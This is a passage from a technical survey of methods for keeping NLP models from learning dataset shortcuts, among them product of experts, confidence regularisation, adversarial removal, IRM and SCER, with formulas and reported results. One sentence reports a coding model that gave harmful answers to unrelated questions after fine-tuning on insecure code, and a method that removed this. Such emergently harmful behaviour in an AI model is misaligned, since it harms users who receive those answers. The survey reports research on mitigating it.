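p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b), where g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h))

Here h is the main model's last hidden layer and w is a vector learned in training. The formula keeps g positive, so the model cannot reverse the bias-only prediction. When g is 1, this is product of experts, and when g is 0, the bias-only model has no effect. In the two-token experiment, g averaged 1.9 where the front token was informative and 0 where it was random. Accuracy on random tokens was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for product of experts and 63.2% for ordinary training.

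The main model can also set g close to 0 everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add an entropy penalty, with a weight μ:

μ · H(softmax(g(x) · log b)), where H(z) = −Σ z_j · log z_j

Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely, which is the case at g = 0, so the penalty pushes g up. It made a large difference on Adversarial SQuAD, a question-answering test that adds distracting sentences to passages. The average g rose from 0.13 to 5.16 with the penalty. The score for overlap with the correct answer was 42.5 with ordinary training, 42.3 with learned-mixin alone and 51.8 with learned-mixin plus the penalty. However, the score on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 75.9. Clark and colleagues also used the test sets to choose μ, with values from 0.005 to 2, so the gains are probably overstated. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with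 Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), a follow-up, used a separate out-of-distribution development set.

The extra flexibility did not help BERT on HANS. Reweighting raised its score from 62.4% to 69.2%, and product of experts raised it to 67.9%. Learned-mixin reached only 64.0%, or 66.2% with the entropy penalty. Scores varied a lot between runs, so the order of reweighting and product of experts is uncertain.

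### Confidence regularisation

Clark and colleagues noted that their methods effectively reduce the amount of training data, because the main model learns less from examples that the bias-only model handles well. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues proposed confidence regularisation, which keeps every example but changes the main model's training targets.

It starts with a teacher, a copy of the main model fine-tuned on the full dataset with the ordinary loss. Each example gets a bias weight β, equal to b_y. The method then softens the teacher's probabilities t and trains the main model to match them:

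s_j = t_j^(1−β) / Σ_k t_k^(1−β)

L = −Σ_j s_j · log p_j

When β is 0, the targets are the teacher's probabilities. As β approaches 1, the targets become equal. Suppose the teacher gives 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and β is 0.9. Raising these probabilities to the power 0.1 gives 0.995, 0.704 and 0.676, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.42, 0.30 and 0.28. The correct label still has the highest probability, but the loss now discourages the model from giving it a probability near 1.

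The table compares the push on the correct label's logit when the main model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with the same teacher output each time. A negative number means the loss pushes the model's confidence down.

| Loss | Easy example (bias-only model gives the correct label 0.9) | Hard example (bias-only model gives the correct label 0.05 and the main model's second choice 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
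| Example reweighting | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Product of experts | 0.036 | 0.90 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.18 | 0.34 |

Under product of experts, the hard example influences the main model 25 times as strongly as the easy one. If what helps on hard examples hurts on easy ones, the main model can get the easy ones wrong with little increase in loss, because the bias-only model keeps the combined prediction correct during training. In this sense, the method discards useful information from easy examples. Confidence regularisation instead requires the main model's own output to match the target, and the loss is lowest only when that output ranks the correct label first.

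Confidence regularisation keeps the signal from easy examples because the main model has to answer them itself, not because the push is stronger. On the easy example, a main model that gave each label a probability of one third would get a push of about 0.09, compared with 0.10 under product of experts.

### The 2020 results on MNLI and HANS

Utama and colleagues compared the methods on BERT-base, training each five times. With a bias-only model for word overlap, average HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.2% under product of experts and to 69.1% under confidence regularisation. Learned-mixin reached 64.9% with its default entropy penalty. Confidence regularisation left accuracy on the MNLI development set at 84.3%, the same as the baseline, while product of experts lowered accuracy on the MNLI test set by 1.6 points.

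They traced most of the drop in MNLI accuracy to the examples that the bias-only model could solve. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored MNLI accuracy to the baseline, but performance on HANS became poor again.

Part of the gain from confidence regularisation comes simply from training on a teacher's outputs. Training on unsoftened outputs raised the HANS score to 64.4%, and using the softened probabilities only to weight examples raised it to 65.3%, so neither part alone explains the full gain. The method also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on MNLI from 9.0 points to 5.4. However, the unchanged MNLI score may mean that the model still uses word overlap, but with less confidence.

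Utama and colleagues tested each penalised model only on the challenge set that matched its bias-only model. They used HANS to test the models penalised for word overlap, and MNLI-hard, the test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, to test those penalised for hypothesis-only cues. On the matched-genre part of MNLI-hard, the baseline scored 76.8%, confidence regularisation 78.3% and product of experts 79.8%. These results can't show whether the model that improved on HANS still relied on negation words, or had come to rely on them more.

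Confidence regularisation was much less effective on Quora Question Pairs, where almost 80% of the training examples can be classified from overlap alone. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the training examples, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the softened targets therefore gave the labels nearly equal probabilities and carried little information. On the PAWS pairs that are not paraphrases, confidence regularisation raised accuracy only from 9.8% to 19.8%. Product of experts raised it to 49.9%, but accuracy on the PAWS pairs that are paraphrases fell from 96.9% to 71.0%.

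Adding a small number of counterexamples to the training data helped. With 2,500 PAWS pairs included, confidence regularisation scored 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training on the same mixture. So the penalty may still improve accuracy once counterexamples are added, even when the original dataset is too biased for it to work alone.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

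These bias-only models all depend on someone having already found the shortcut. In 2020, two groups replaced them with ordinary classifiers that were too weak to learn much beyond the shortcut.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) used TinyBERT, a version of BERT with 4 million parameters instead of 110 million. After fine-tuning, it scored 67% on MNLI. On HANS, it classified 99.8% of the entailments correctly but only 0.4% of the non-entailments, as would be expected from a model that relied on word overlap for almost every example.

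They also read 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation, and entailment for 51%, mostly when the sentences shared at least five words, although neither shortcut had been specified in advance.

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) kept the full-sized model but trained it on very little data. They had planted a shortcut in MNLI and found that BERT learned it early in training. BERT soon scored 100% on test examples where the shortcut was right and almost 0% where it was wrong.

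For MNLI, they trained the weak model on 2,000 examples for three epochs, or passes through the data. They aimed for 60–70% accuracy on unseen training examples, with more than 90% of predictions having a confidence above 0.9. A model stopped during its first pass was too unsure of its answers to separate easy examples from hard ones. With the weak model, product of experts reached 68.5% on HANS, about the same as with a hand-built overlap model, but MNLI accuracy fell to 80.7%. MNLI accuracy probably fell because the weak model picks up several shortcuts, so the loss discounts more of the data.

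Utama and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy by making the weak model's predictions gradually less confident during training, which restored some of the weight given to easy examples. MNLI accuracy recovered to 81.9%, while HANS accuracy fell to 66.8%. In a test on Quora and PAWS, removing the weak model's influence completely by the end of training returned the main model to baseline performance, so the main model can apparently still pick up shortcuts late in training.

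### What weak learners assume

Both approaches assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task. They therefore miss shortcuts that are too subtle for the weak model to learn, and they also penalise any useful evidence that is easy to learn.

They also assume that the main model would solve the easy examples the same way the weak one does. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this by deleting one token at a time and measuring how much each model's score for the correct label changed. They compared BERT with two kinds of weak model, TinyBERT and a classifier that saw only part of the input, on examples that BERT and the weak model both got right.

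On MNLI, BERT relied on clearly different words from the weak model in 32% of these examples, whichever weak model was used. On FEVER, the share was close to half with TinyBERT and about a third with the other weak model. In one pair, the hypothesis-only model predicted contradiction mainly from the word "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. Discounting such examples wastes useful data. But BERT may sometimes have relied on a different shortcut, so some of these examples may not be safe to keep at full weight.

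### When the weak model learns the task

As the weak model gets stronger, it is right more often and with more confidence, but increasingly because it has learned the task rather than just the shortcut. Product of experts then discourages the main model from learning the task. Sanh and colleagues showed how harmful this can be by replacing TinyBERT, their weak model, with a 41-million-parameter BERT.

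| Training of the main BERT model | MNLI | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Product of experts with TinyBERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| Same, plus 0.3 times the ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |
| Product of experts with the 41-million-parameter model | 28% | 3% | 97% |

In the last row, the main model is worse than chance on MNLI. The larger weak model solved most of the training data, so the main model's strongest gradients came from the few examples that the weak model confidently got wrong. The main model scored 97% on non-entailments, but its average over both halves of HANS was 50%, the score for guessing. With TinyBERT, the average rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, much less than the 30-point gain on non-entailments.

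The third row adds back some of the ordinary loss, which limits the damage when the weak model has learned something useful. This worked well on question answering, where the score on one set of adversarial questions was 54.0 with the ordinary loss, 54.9 with product of experts alone and 56.8 with both. Sanh and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT had learned more useful information for this task, so discounting everything it had learned was a mistake.

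A very common shortcut causes problems even if the weak model has learned only that shortcut. When Sanh and colleagues added one that matched the label in nearly all of 20,000 training examples, product of experts failed too, because there were too few counterexamples to learn the task from.

### Bias experts

Some researchers later tried to make the bias-only model a better detector. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) derived it from the main model's shallow representations and trained the two together, with no separate weak model.

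*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a problem with using a three-way classifier as the weak model. The classifier's probabilities must add up to one, so a low probability for two labels means a high probability for the third. It may therefore assign a high probability to "neutral" when a pair has neither high overlap nor a negation, and the loss will treat that pair as one solved by a shortcut.

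Their solution is a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, which they call a *bias expert*. For the entailment label, for example, the expert only decides whether a pair is an entailment. TinyBERT first gives each example's correct label a probability q. The expert for label i, whose output is e_i, then trains on these losses, averaged separately over the two kinds of example:

- −q^α · log e_i for examples with label i
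- −(1 − q)^α · log(1 − e_i) for all other examples

The weights emphasise easy examples of each expert's own label and hard examples of the others. Each expert should therefore recognise the shortcuts that point to its own label but not learn those for other labels. A softmax over the experts' outputs gives b for product of experts. As in Sanh and colleagues' version, the main model's loss includes 0.3 times ordinary cross-entropy.

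With this method, BERT scored 72.6% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI, compared with 62.4% and 84.5% for the baseline. In the same comparison, Sanh and colleagues' method scored 67.9% and 83.3%. When Jeon and colleagues stopped training the experts after 10,000 steps, the main model matched that 83.3% on MNLI and still scored 71.0% on HANS, so its advantage on HANS does not come only from losing more accuracy on MNLI.

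The separate classifiers and the weighting both contributed, since removing both brought the HANS score back to 67.9%. But the main model was still right on only 26.4% of non-entailments in which the hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch of the premise. The method also requires choosing α, and setting it too high lowered accuracy on both MNLI and HANS.

### Newer methods

Weak models are still in use, but not always to discount examples. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, argue that reweighting mostly changes a model's final classification layer and leaves the shortcut in its internal representations. Their method, InterpoLL, uses TinyBERT only to sort the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. For each example x_i that TinyBERT gets right, they pick a random example x_j with the same label that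 it gets wrong, and blend the main model's representations f of the two:

z = (1 − r) · f(x_i) + r · f(x_j)

The share r is chosen at random between 0 and 0.5. The main model is then trained to predict the label from z with the ordinary loss. Because the two examples have the same label but x_j probably breaks the shortcut, blending them weakens the shortcut without changing the correct label.

Korakakis and colleagues also reran the older methods, with five runs each. On HANS, product of experts scored 69.7%, the weak-learner method 71.8% and confidence regularisation 71.9%, while InterpoLL scored 75.6%. InterpoLL's MNLI accuracy was 84.6%, only 0.3 points below the baseline. It also helped larger models, raising the HANS score of the 3-billion-parameter T5 from 78.9% to 84.5%.

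*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) divides each example's loss by a power of the bias-only model's highest probability, whichever label that belongs to. Despite the title, this is a form of reweighting, not a product of experts. An example that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong receives as little weight as one it gets confidently right, even though the former could teach the main model not to use the shortcut. On SNLI, the method reduced agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The figure comparing penalty strengths shows simulated results, so it offers no evidence for the recommended setting.

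Other recent methods look for the unnamed shortcut inside the main model. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) introduces GRASP, which finds a suspect factor in the model's representations without labels. It then removes part of each training step, a technique called gradient projection, to keep the model from relying more on that factor as it is fine-tuned. One test used a 32-billion-parameter coding model that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance.

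In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) act after fine-tuning. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and use singular value decomposition to break the difference into components ordered by size. Keeping only the largest components reduced the accuracy gap between groups in CivilComments by up to a factor of five, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Keeping the smallest components or a random selection did not explain the result, and neither did restricting the update to the same number of components during training. But when fine-tuning had only a shortcut to learn, the model with only the largest components reverted to the original. The method therefore depends on the task and the shortcut occupying different parts of the update.

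## Penalties on representations and on differences between groups

Penalties built from a bias-only model do not directly constrain the main model's internal representations, and according to Korakakis and colleagues, the shortcut often remains there. Other penalties act on those representations or compare groups of examples that differ in the shortcut. Most of these need someone to record whether the shortcut is present in each example.

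A network's *encoder* turns the text into a vector, the *hidden state*, and a final layer computes the label scores from it.

| Penalty | What raises the loss | Labels needed besides the task label |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial removal | A second classifier can recover the shortcut from the hidden state | The shortcut's value, or a part of the input that carries only the shortcut |
| Distribution matching | Predictions differ between examples with and without the shortcut | The shortcut's value in every training example |
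| Invariant risk minimisation | Different subsets of the data call for different levels of confidence | Subsets in which the shortcut is more and less reliable |
| SCER | The final layer's weights point along the shortcut's direction | The shortcut's value in every training and validation example |
| CDRE penalty | The directions for the task and the shortcut line up | The shortcut's value in a balanced set of examples |

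### Adversarial removal

The final layer can't use a shortcut that no classifier can recover from the hidden state. Adversarial removal therefore trains a second classifier, the adversary, to recover the shortcut, and trains the encoder to make the adversary fail.

*On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) applied this to SNLI, where a classifier that reads only the hypothesis gets about 69% of examples right and always guessing the most common label gets 34%. The model, InferSent, predates BERT and encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately, as vectors p and h. The main classifier predicts the label from both vectors, and the adversary predicts the same label from h alone, so nobody has to list the give-away words. For a shortcut such as the mention of an identity, the adversary would instead predict whether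 the text mentions one, and every training example would need a label for that.

The two sides minimise different losses:

Hypothesis encoder: L_task(p, h) − λ · L_adv(h)

Adversary: L_adv(h)

A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary lets one training step update both. It passes h unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The step therefore updates the adversary's weights to reduce its error, and the encoder's weights to reduce the task loss and increase the adversary's error.

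A companion paper, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019), derives this objective from a different task. Suppose the model had to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label. Give-away words in the hypothesis would be no help. By Bayes' rule,

log p(premise | label, hypothesis) = log p(label | premise, hypothesis) − log p(label | hypothesis) + log p(premise | hypothesis)

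If the last term is constant, maximising the rest gives the adversarial objective with λ = 1. Treating it as constant assumes that premises and hypotheses are paired at random when the label is ignored. This is at best an approximation for SNLI, because crowdworkers wrote each hypothesis in response to a premise.

On SNLI, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6% on the ordinary test set. It also fell from 68.0% to 66.3% on SNLI-hard, a subset filtered to contain fewer give-aways, although a less biased model should gain there. A second version replaced some premises with random ones and penalised the model for still predicting the original label. It scored 78.3% on the ordinary test set and 55.6% on SNLI-hard. One flaw is that a neutral pair usually stays neutral when the premise changes, so the penalty also applies to many correct answers.

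Belinkov and colleagues then froze the trained hypothesis encoder and fitted a new classifier to its output. The new classifier did nearly as well as a hypothesis-only model trained from scratch, so the encoder still held the information that the original adversary could no longer extract. Even with a randomly weighted encoder, a classifier reached 63% accuracy, probably because the pretrained word vectors, which stayed fixed in training, already carry much of the information. An adversary's failure during training is therefore weak evidence that the information has been removed, and fitting a new classifier to the frozen encoder is a better test. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) replaces the single adversary with several.

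The companion paper reports better results on other datasets. A model trained on SNLI with the adversary beat the baseline on nine of twelve test sets, but lost an average of 1.1 points on SNLI. Most gains were below two points, and the largest, 6.5 points, came on a dataset whose give-aways differ greatly from SNLI's. But Belinkov and colleagues chose the best of 36 settings separately for each test set, using labelled development data from that source, while the baseline had only one setting. Picking the best of 36 noisy scores could by itself produce some of the smaller gains.

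Stronger penalties raised accuracy on SICK, another NLI dataset with three labels, from 26% to 37%, barely above random guessing. The same settings lowered accuracy on SNLI-hard by 4.2 points.

### Matching distributions

Distribution matching needs no adversary. It compares the model's outputs on examples with the shortcut to its outputs on examples without it, and penalises the difference. A common measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

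MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are independent draws from P, b and b′ are independent draws from Q, and k is a similarity score that is high when two values are close. If the groups have the same distribution, values are on average as similar across groups as within them, so the terms cancel. For suitable choices of k, the result is zero only when the distributions are the same.

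Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, compare two ways of applying it. Let f be the model's output, z the shortcut (0 or 1) and y the label:

Overall matching: P = MMD(f given z = 0, f given z = 1)

Matching within labels: P = Σ_y MMD(f given z = 0 and y, f given z = 1 and y)

In each training step, the method computes P on the current batch, multiplies it by λ and adds it to cross-entropy.

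Whether the penalty works can depend on whether it matches predictions overall or within labels. In the earlier worked example, the task evidence is right 80% of the time, the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the two are independent given the label. A model that ignores the shortcut predicts label 1 for 80% of the examples that have label 1 and 20% of those that don't. Examples with the shortcut mostly have label 1, so the model predicts label 1 for 74% of them, compared with 26% of the examples without it. Overall matching therefore penalises this model heavily even though it ignores the shortcut, while matching within labels gives it a penalty of zero.

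In other datasets, overall matching is the right choice. Veitch and colleagues prove that the answer depends on how the data came about:

- If the label causes the text, a model that ignores the shortcut satisfies the within-label condition. MNLI is like this, because crowdworkers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it.
- If the text causes the label and a common cause links the shortcut to the label, such a model satisfies the overall condition.
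- If the text causes the label and the link comes from the way someone selected the examples, the within-label condition applies again, provided that the shortcut has no real bearing on the label.

Votes on whether a product review is helpful illustrate the second case. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. Suppose book reviews are more positive than others and book buyers vote "helpful" more readily. Positive sentiment then predicts helpfulness without causing it. Among reviews with many votes, the negative ones are less often about books, so they probably had to be better written to earn votes. A model that judges only the writing will therefore score these negative reviews higher on average than the positive ones. Matching within labels would penalise the model for this difference, while overall matching would not.

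The experiments with BERT mostly agree with the theory. In Amazon clothing reviews, Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" so that they carried information about the star rating. After training with within-label matching, switching the altered words changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews. The best result with overall matching was 2.8%, and making its predictions stable greatly reduced accuracy. In predicting whether a product had the tag "Clothing", a model trained with overall matching was more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives than one trained without a penalty. On the helpfulness task, overall matching was more robust as the link between sentiment and votes changed.

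On MNLI, where the shortcut was negation, within-label matching considerably improved worst-group accuracy while slightly reducing overall accuracy. Overall matching did not improve on the baseline.

These results fit a theorem that, among all models that ignore the shortcut, the one that does best on the training distribution also does best on any distribution where only the non-causal link between shortcut and label has changed. The proof assumes, among other things, that the labels remain equally frequent. The theorem covers a version of MNLI in which negation no longer predicts contradiction, but not a move from MNLI to a dataset with different topics and writers.

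Matching distributions does not guarantee that individual predictions stay the same. A model could raise its score on half the examples when the shortcut appears and lower it on the other half, leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A model that gives every input the same label also satisfies both conditions. Veitch and colleagues found that their model did this on MNLI when λ was too high, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

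A penalty on differences between groups is also hard to compute when one group is rare. In one standard split of MNLI by label and negation, the smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. About four in five random batches of 32 would contain no pairs from that group, so it could not be compared with the others. Larger batches, or sampling each group separately, would help.

Even a perfectly invariant model can lose useful information. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, which makes the review more helpful. A model that must not respond to enthusiasm in any way loses that information too. Joshi and colleagues raise a similar objection about negation in NLI.

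### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) divides the training data into subsets, or environments, in which the shortcut has different reliability. It then looks for a representation that allows the same final classifier to be optimal in all of them. The practical version minimises

L = Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (∂R_e(w · f)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

where R_e is the average cross-entropy in environment e. The number w multiplies the model's output scores and stays fixed at 1. The derivative measures whether making the model slightly more or less confident would reduce the loss in that environment. With more than two labels, w becomes a vector and the penalty uses the squared length of the gradient.

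Suppose a shortcut is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while the task evidence is right 80% of the time in both. A model that follows either one with 80% confidence has the same average cross-entropy, 0.50, so the ordinary loss does not favour either. But the model that follows the shortcut is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. Its derivatives are about 0.14 and −0.14, and its penalty, the sum of their squares, is 0.038, while the other model's is zero. This difference has little effect unless λ is large, and common settings start at around 100. If the shortcut were equally reliable in both environments, the penalty would not distinguish it from the task evidence at any λ.

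In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRM on increasingly realistic NLI data. The first task used single letters, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if their first letters matched. An extra letter at the end of the hypothesis agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, which made the extra letter a better predictor than the real rule. In the test data, the extra letter always disagreed with the label. Ordinary training scored 0% on this data, and IRM scored 100%.

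Next, they put a token naming a label in front of each SNLI hypothesis and fine-tuned BERT on this data. The token named the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

| Training | Token right 80% of the time at test | Token right 33% of the time | Token always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted tokens | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Planted tokens, ordinary loss | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
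| Planted tokens, IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

IRM recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the tokens. There was also less accuracy to recover than in the letter task. BERT is right about 90% of the time without the tokens, so the token was a weaker predictor than the sentences, and ordinary training did not make the model rely on it entirely.

Natural shortcuts don't come with environments, so Dranker and colleagues built them using a bias-only model. The model sorted the examples by whether the shortcut pointed to the right label, pointed to a wrong one, or didn't clearly favour any label. They then sampled from the three sets to create environments in which the shortcut had the desired strength. The method therefore needs either a label for the shortcut or a good model of it, as product of experts does.

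In this last setting, IRM still did better than ordinary training on the shifted test sets, but the advantage was small and varied a lot between random seeds. IRM tended to do better only when the training set was large and the shortcut was strong and present in most examples. Otherwise, ordinary training did better.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) shows theoretically that the penalty used in practice can differ greatly from the original idea of invariant risk minimization, and can lead to worse results in new environments than ordinary training. The penalty is also very sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

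### SCER

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, start from a formula for the error in the worst group. They assume two labels, a two-valued shortcut, hidden states that follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group, and a shortcut that almost always agrees with the label in training. In the usual case, the worst-group error is then

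E = Φ(S/2 − C/2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. S measures how far the final layer's weights point along the shortcut's direction, and C does the same for the task's direction. If S is 1 and C is 3, the error is Φ(−1), or about 16%. Reducing S to zero lowers it to Φ(−1.5), or about 7%.

Their method, SCER, turns these two quantities into a penalty and a reward. Let μ(y, d) be the average hidden state of the examples with label y and shortcut value d. The two directions are:

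- Δ_spur, the average of |μ(y, d₁) − μ(y, d₂)| over labels, which compares examples with the same label and different shortcut values
- Δ_core, the average of |μ(y₁, d) − μ(y₂, d)| over shortcut values, which compares examples with the same shortcut value and different labels

For a final layer with one weight vector β_j for each of m labels, the shortcut term simplifies to

L_spur = (1/m) Σ_j (β_j · Δ_spur) / ‖β_j‖_Σ, where ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv)

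and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. L_core has the same form with Δ_core. Each training step then does the following:

1. Compute the average loss in each group of examples that share a label and a shortcut value.
2. Multiply each group's weight q_g by exp(η · loss_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one. The weighted sum of the group losses is L_worst.
3. Compute the group averages, the covariance matrix and the two alignment terms.
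4. Update the model to reduce L_worst + λ_spur · L_spur − λ_core · L_core.

SCER uses an existing method, group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), for its first two steps and adds the rest. GroupDRO puts more weight on the groups with the highest loss.

The published penalty does not quite match the theorem, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments. The theorem uses signed differences between the averages, while the definitions above take the absolute value of each component. This turns a difference of (1, −1) into (1, 1), which is at right angles to the original. The formula also averages signed values over the labels. In a two-label model whose weight vectors are exact opposites, these values cancel, and L_spur is zero however much the model uses the shortcut.

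Park and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments and on MNLI, where the shortcut was negation. LISA, one of the methods they compared, trains on blends of examples from different groups.

| Method | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, overall | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 63.7% | 85.4% | 66.8% | 80.9% |
| MMD penalty | 54.5% | 84.6% | 69.1% | 78.8% |
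| IRM | 63.2% | 85.5% | 63.6% | 77.8% |
| LISA | 73.7% | 82.7% | 73.3% | 80.3% |
| GroupDRO | 70.6% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 81.1% |
| SCER | 74.0% | 81.7% | 76.8% | 80.4% |

SCER has the highest worst-group accuracy on both datasets, ahead of the next best method by 0.3 and 0.8 points. Neither lead is reliable, because each method was run only three times and SCER's results had spreads of 0.5 to 1.0 points. Most of SCER's improvement on MNLI comes from GroupDRO, which it builds on. GroupDRO alone raised worst-group accuracy by 9.2 points, and SCER raised it by 10.0. On CivilComments, the gains were 6.9 and 10.3 points, so the terms that SCER adds may contribute more there.

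A second comparison used GroupDRO with early stopping and merged the CivilComments identities into one, leaving four groups. SCER scored 82.9% on CivilComments, a lead of 2.5 points, and 77.9% on MNLI, a lead of 4.4 points. But early-stopped GroupDRO scored only 73.5% on MNLI, less than ordinary GroupDRO in the table above, so the size of the lead depends heavily on the set-up.

Park and colleagues varied λ_spur and λ_core only on image data. On coloured digits, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% with neither term, 71.6% with either one alone and 72.8% with both. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, it was 89.0% with neither term, 91.1% with only the shortcut term and 91.0% with only the task term. The best combination of the two reached 91.4%, only slightly higher than with either term alone.

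The case for SCER is strongest when a group is missing from the training data altogether. GroupDRO has no loss to reweight for such a group, but SCER can still estimate the shortcut's direction from the remaining groups. With one of the four combinations of colour and digit removed, SCER scored 59.6% in the worst group and GroupDRO scored 44.1%. Nobody has shown the same on text. SCER depends on accurate group labels. When another algorithm inferred the groups on coloured digits, SCER's overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 65.1% as agreement with the true groups fell from over 95% to about 70%. Choosing the settings and the checkpoint also required group labels on the validation set.

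### The CDRE penalty

Singh, whose experiments on shortcut prevalence came up earlier, uses linear *probes* to find the two directions. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict one property. Singh trains one probe for the task label and one for the shortcut, takes their weight vectors w_c and w_s, and measures the angle between them:

CDRE = |w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖)

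The name stands for "correlation-dependent representational entanglement". A value of 0 means the directions are at right angles, and 1 means they coincide. The idea is that a shortcut does little harm if the model stores it separately from the information it uses for the task.

The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty weighted by λ = 0.1. From step 50 onwards, training refits the two probes every ten steps on a balanced pool of examples and penalises the correlation between the last layer's hidden states projected onto w_c and onto w_s. This correlation is related to the cosine but is not the same. If it is computed on the training batches, it has the same weakness as overall matching, because when the shortcut agrees with the label 99% of the time, the two projections will correlate strongly even in a model that represents the shortcut and the label separately.

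Singh compared three training methods at 99% prevalence, with 10,000 training examples. The third method trains one model normally, then trains a second with five times the weight on the examples the first got wrong. The figures are accuracy on SST-2 text without the shortcut, or on MNLI pairs balanced for word overlap.

| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary loss | CDRE penalty | Extra weight on errors |
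|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |

The penalty raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four of the capitalisation and word-overlap rows, across two models and two tasks. With 2,000 test examples, a tenth of a point is two examples, and sampling error alone would normally spread such gains by around a point. The paper does not explain the coincidence, and it used a single random seed for these comparisons. Plots in its appendix show other seeds, but the variation is labelled "illustrative" in their titles, and they cover the prevalence experiments and the CDRE measurements, not the accuracy gains. Readers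 would be unwise to rely on the size of the effect until someone repeats the experiment.

Singh attributes the speaker-prefix result to the angle. With the speaker prefix, CDRE was below 0.01 for both Llama and Gemma at the end of ordinary training, so the penalty had almost nothing to reduce. For capitalisation, CDRE was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma, and the penalty reduced it to 0.07 and 0.05.

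That may explain why the penalty didn't help, but the prefix was not harmless. Llama was 14.0 points less accurate without the prefix than with it, close to its 15.0-point gap for word overlap. Putting extra weight on errors did reduce the prefix gap, to 11.9 points. The angle is also a less clear guide during training. The plots of Llama's deeper layers show CDRE at roughly 0.1 to 0.15 for both the prefix and word overlap, yet the penalty helped only with word overlap.

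The balanced pool gives the penalty another advantage because it contains examples that break the shortcut, and the 99% data used for ordinary training has very few of those. A fairer baseline would train on the same pool. The test sets are also narrow, because they remove the trained shortcut but otherwise come from the same source as the training data. Singh did not test the penalised models on HANS or on data from any other source.

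### Erasing a direction outright

All these penalties compete with the task loss, so a model can keep some of the shortcut if it is useful enough. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", takes a different approach. This 2023 method edits the hidden states directly, using a formula instead of a training loop, and has no λ. For a shortcut that is either present or absent, let δ be the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, m the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix. Each hidden state h becomes

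h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

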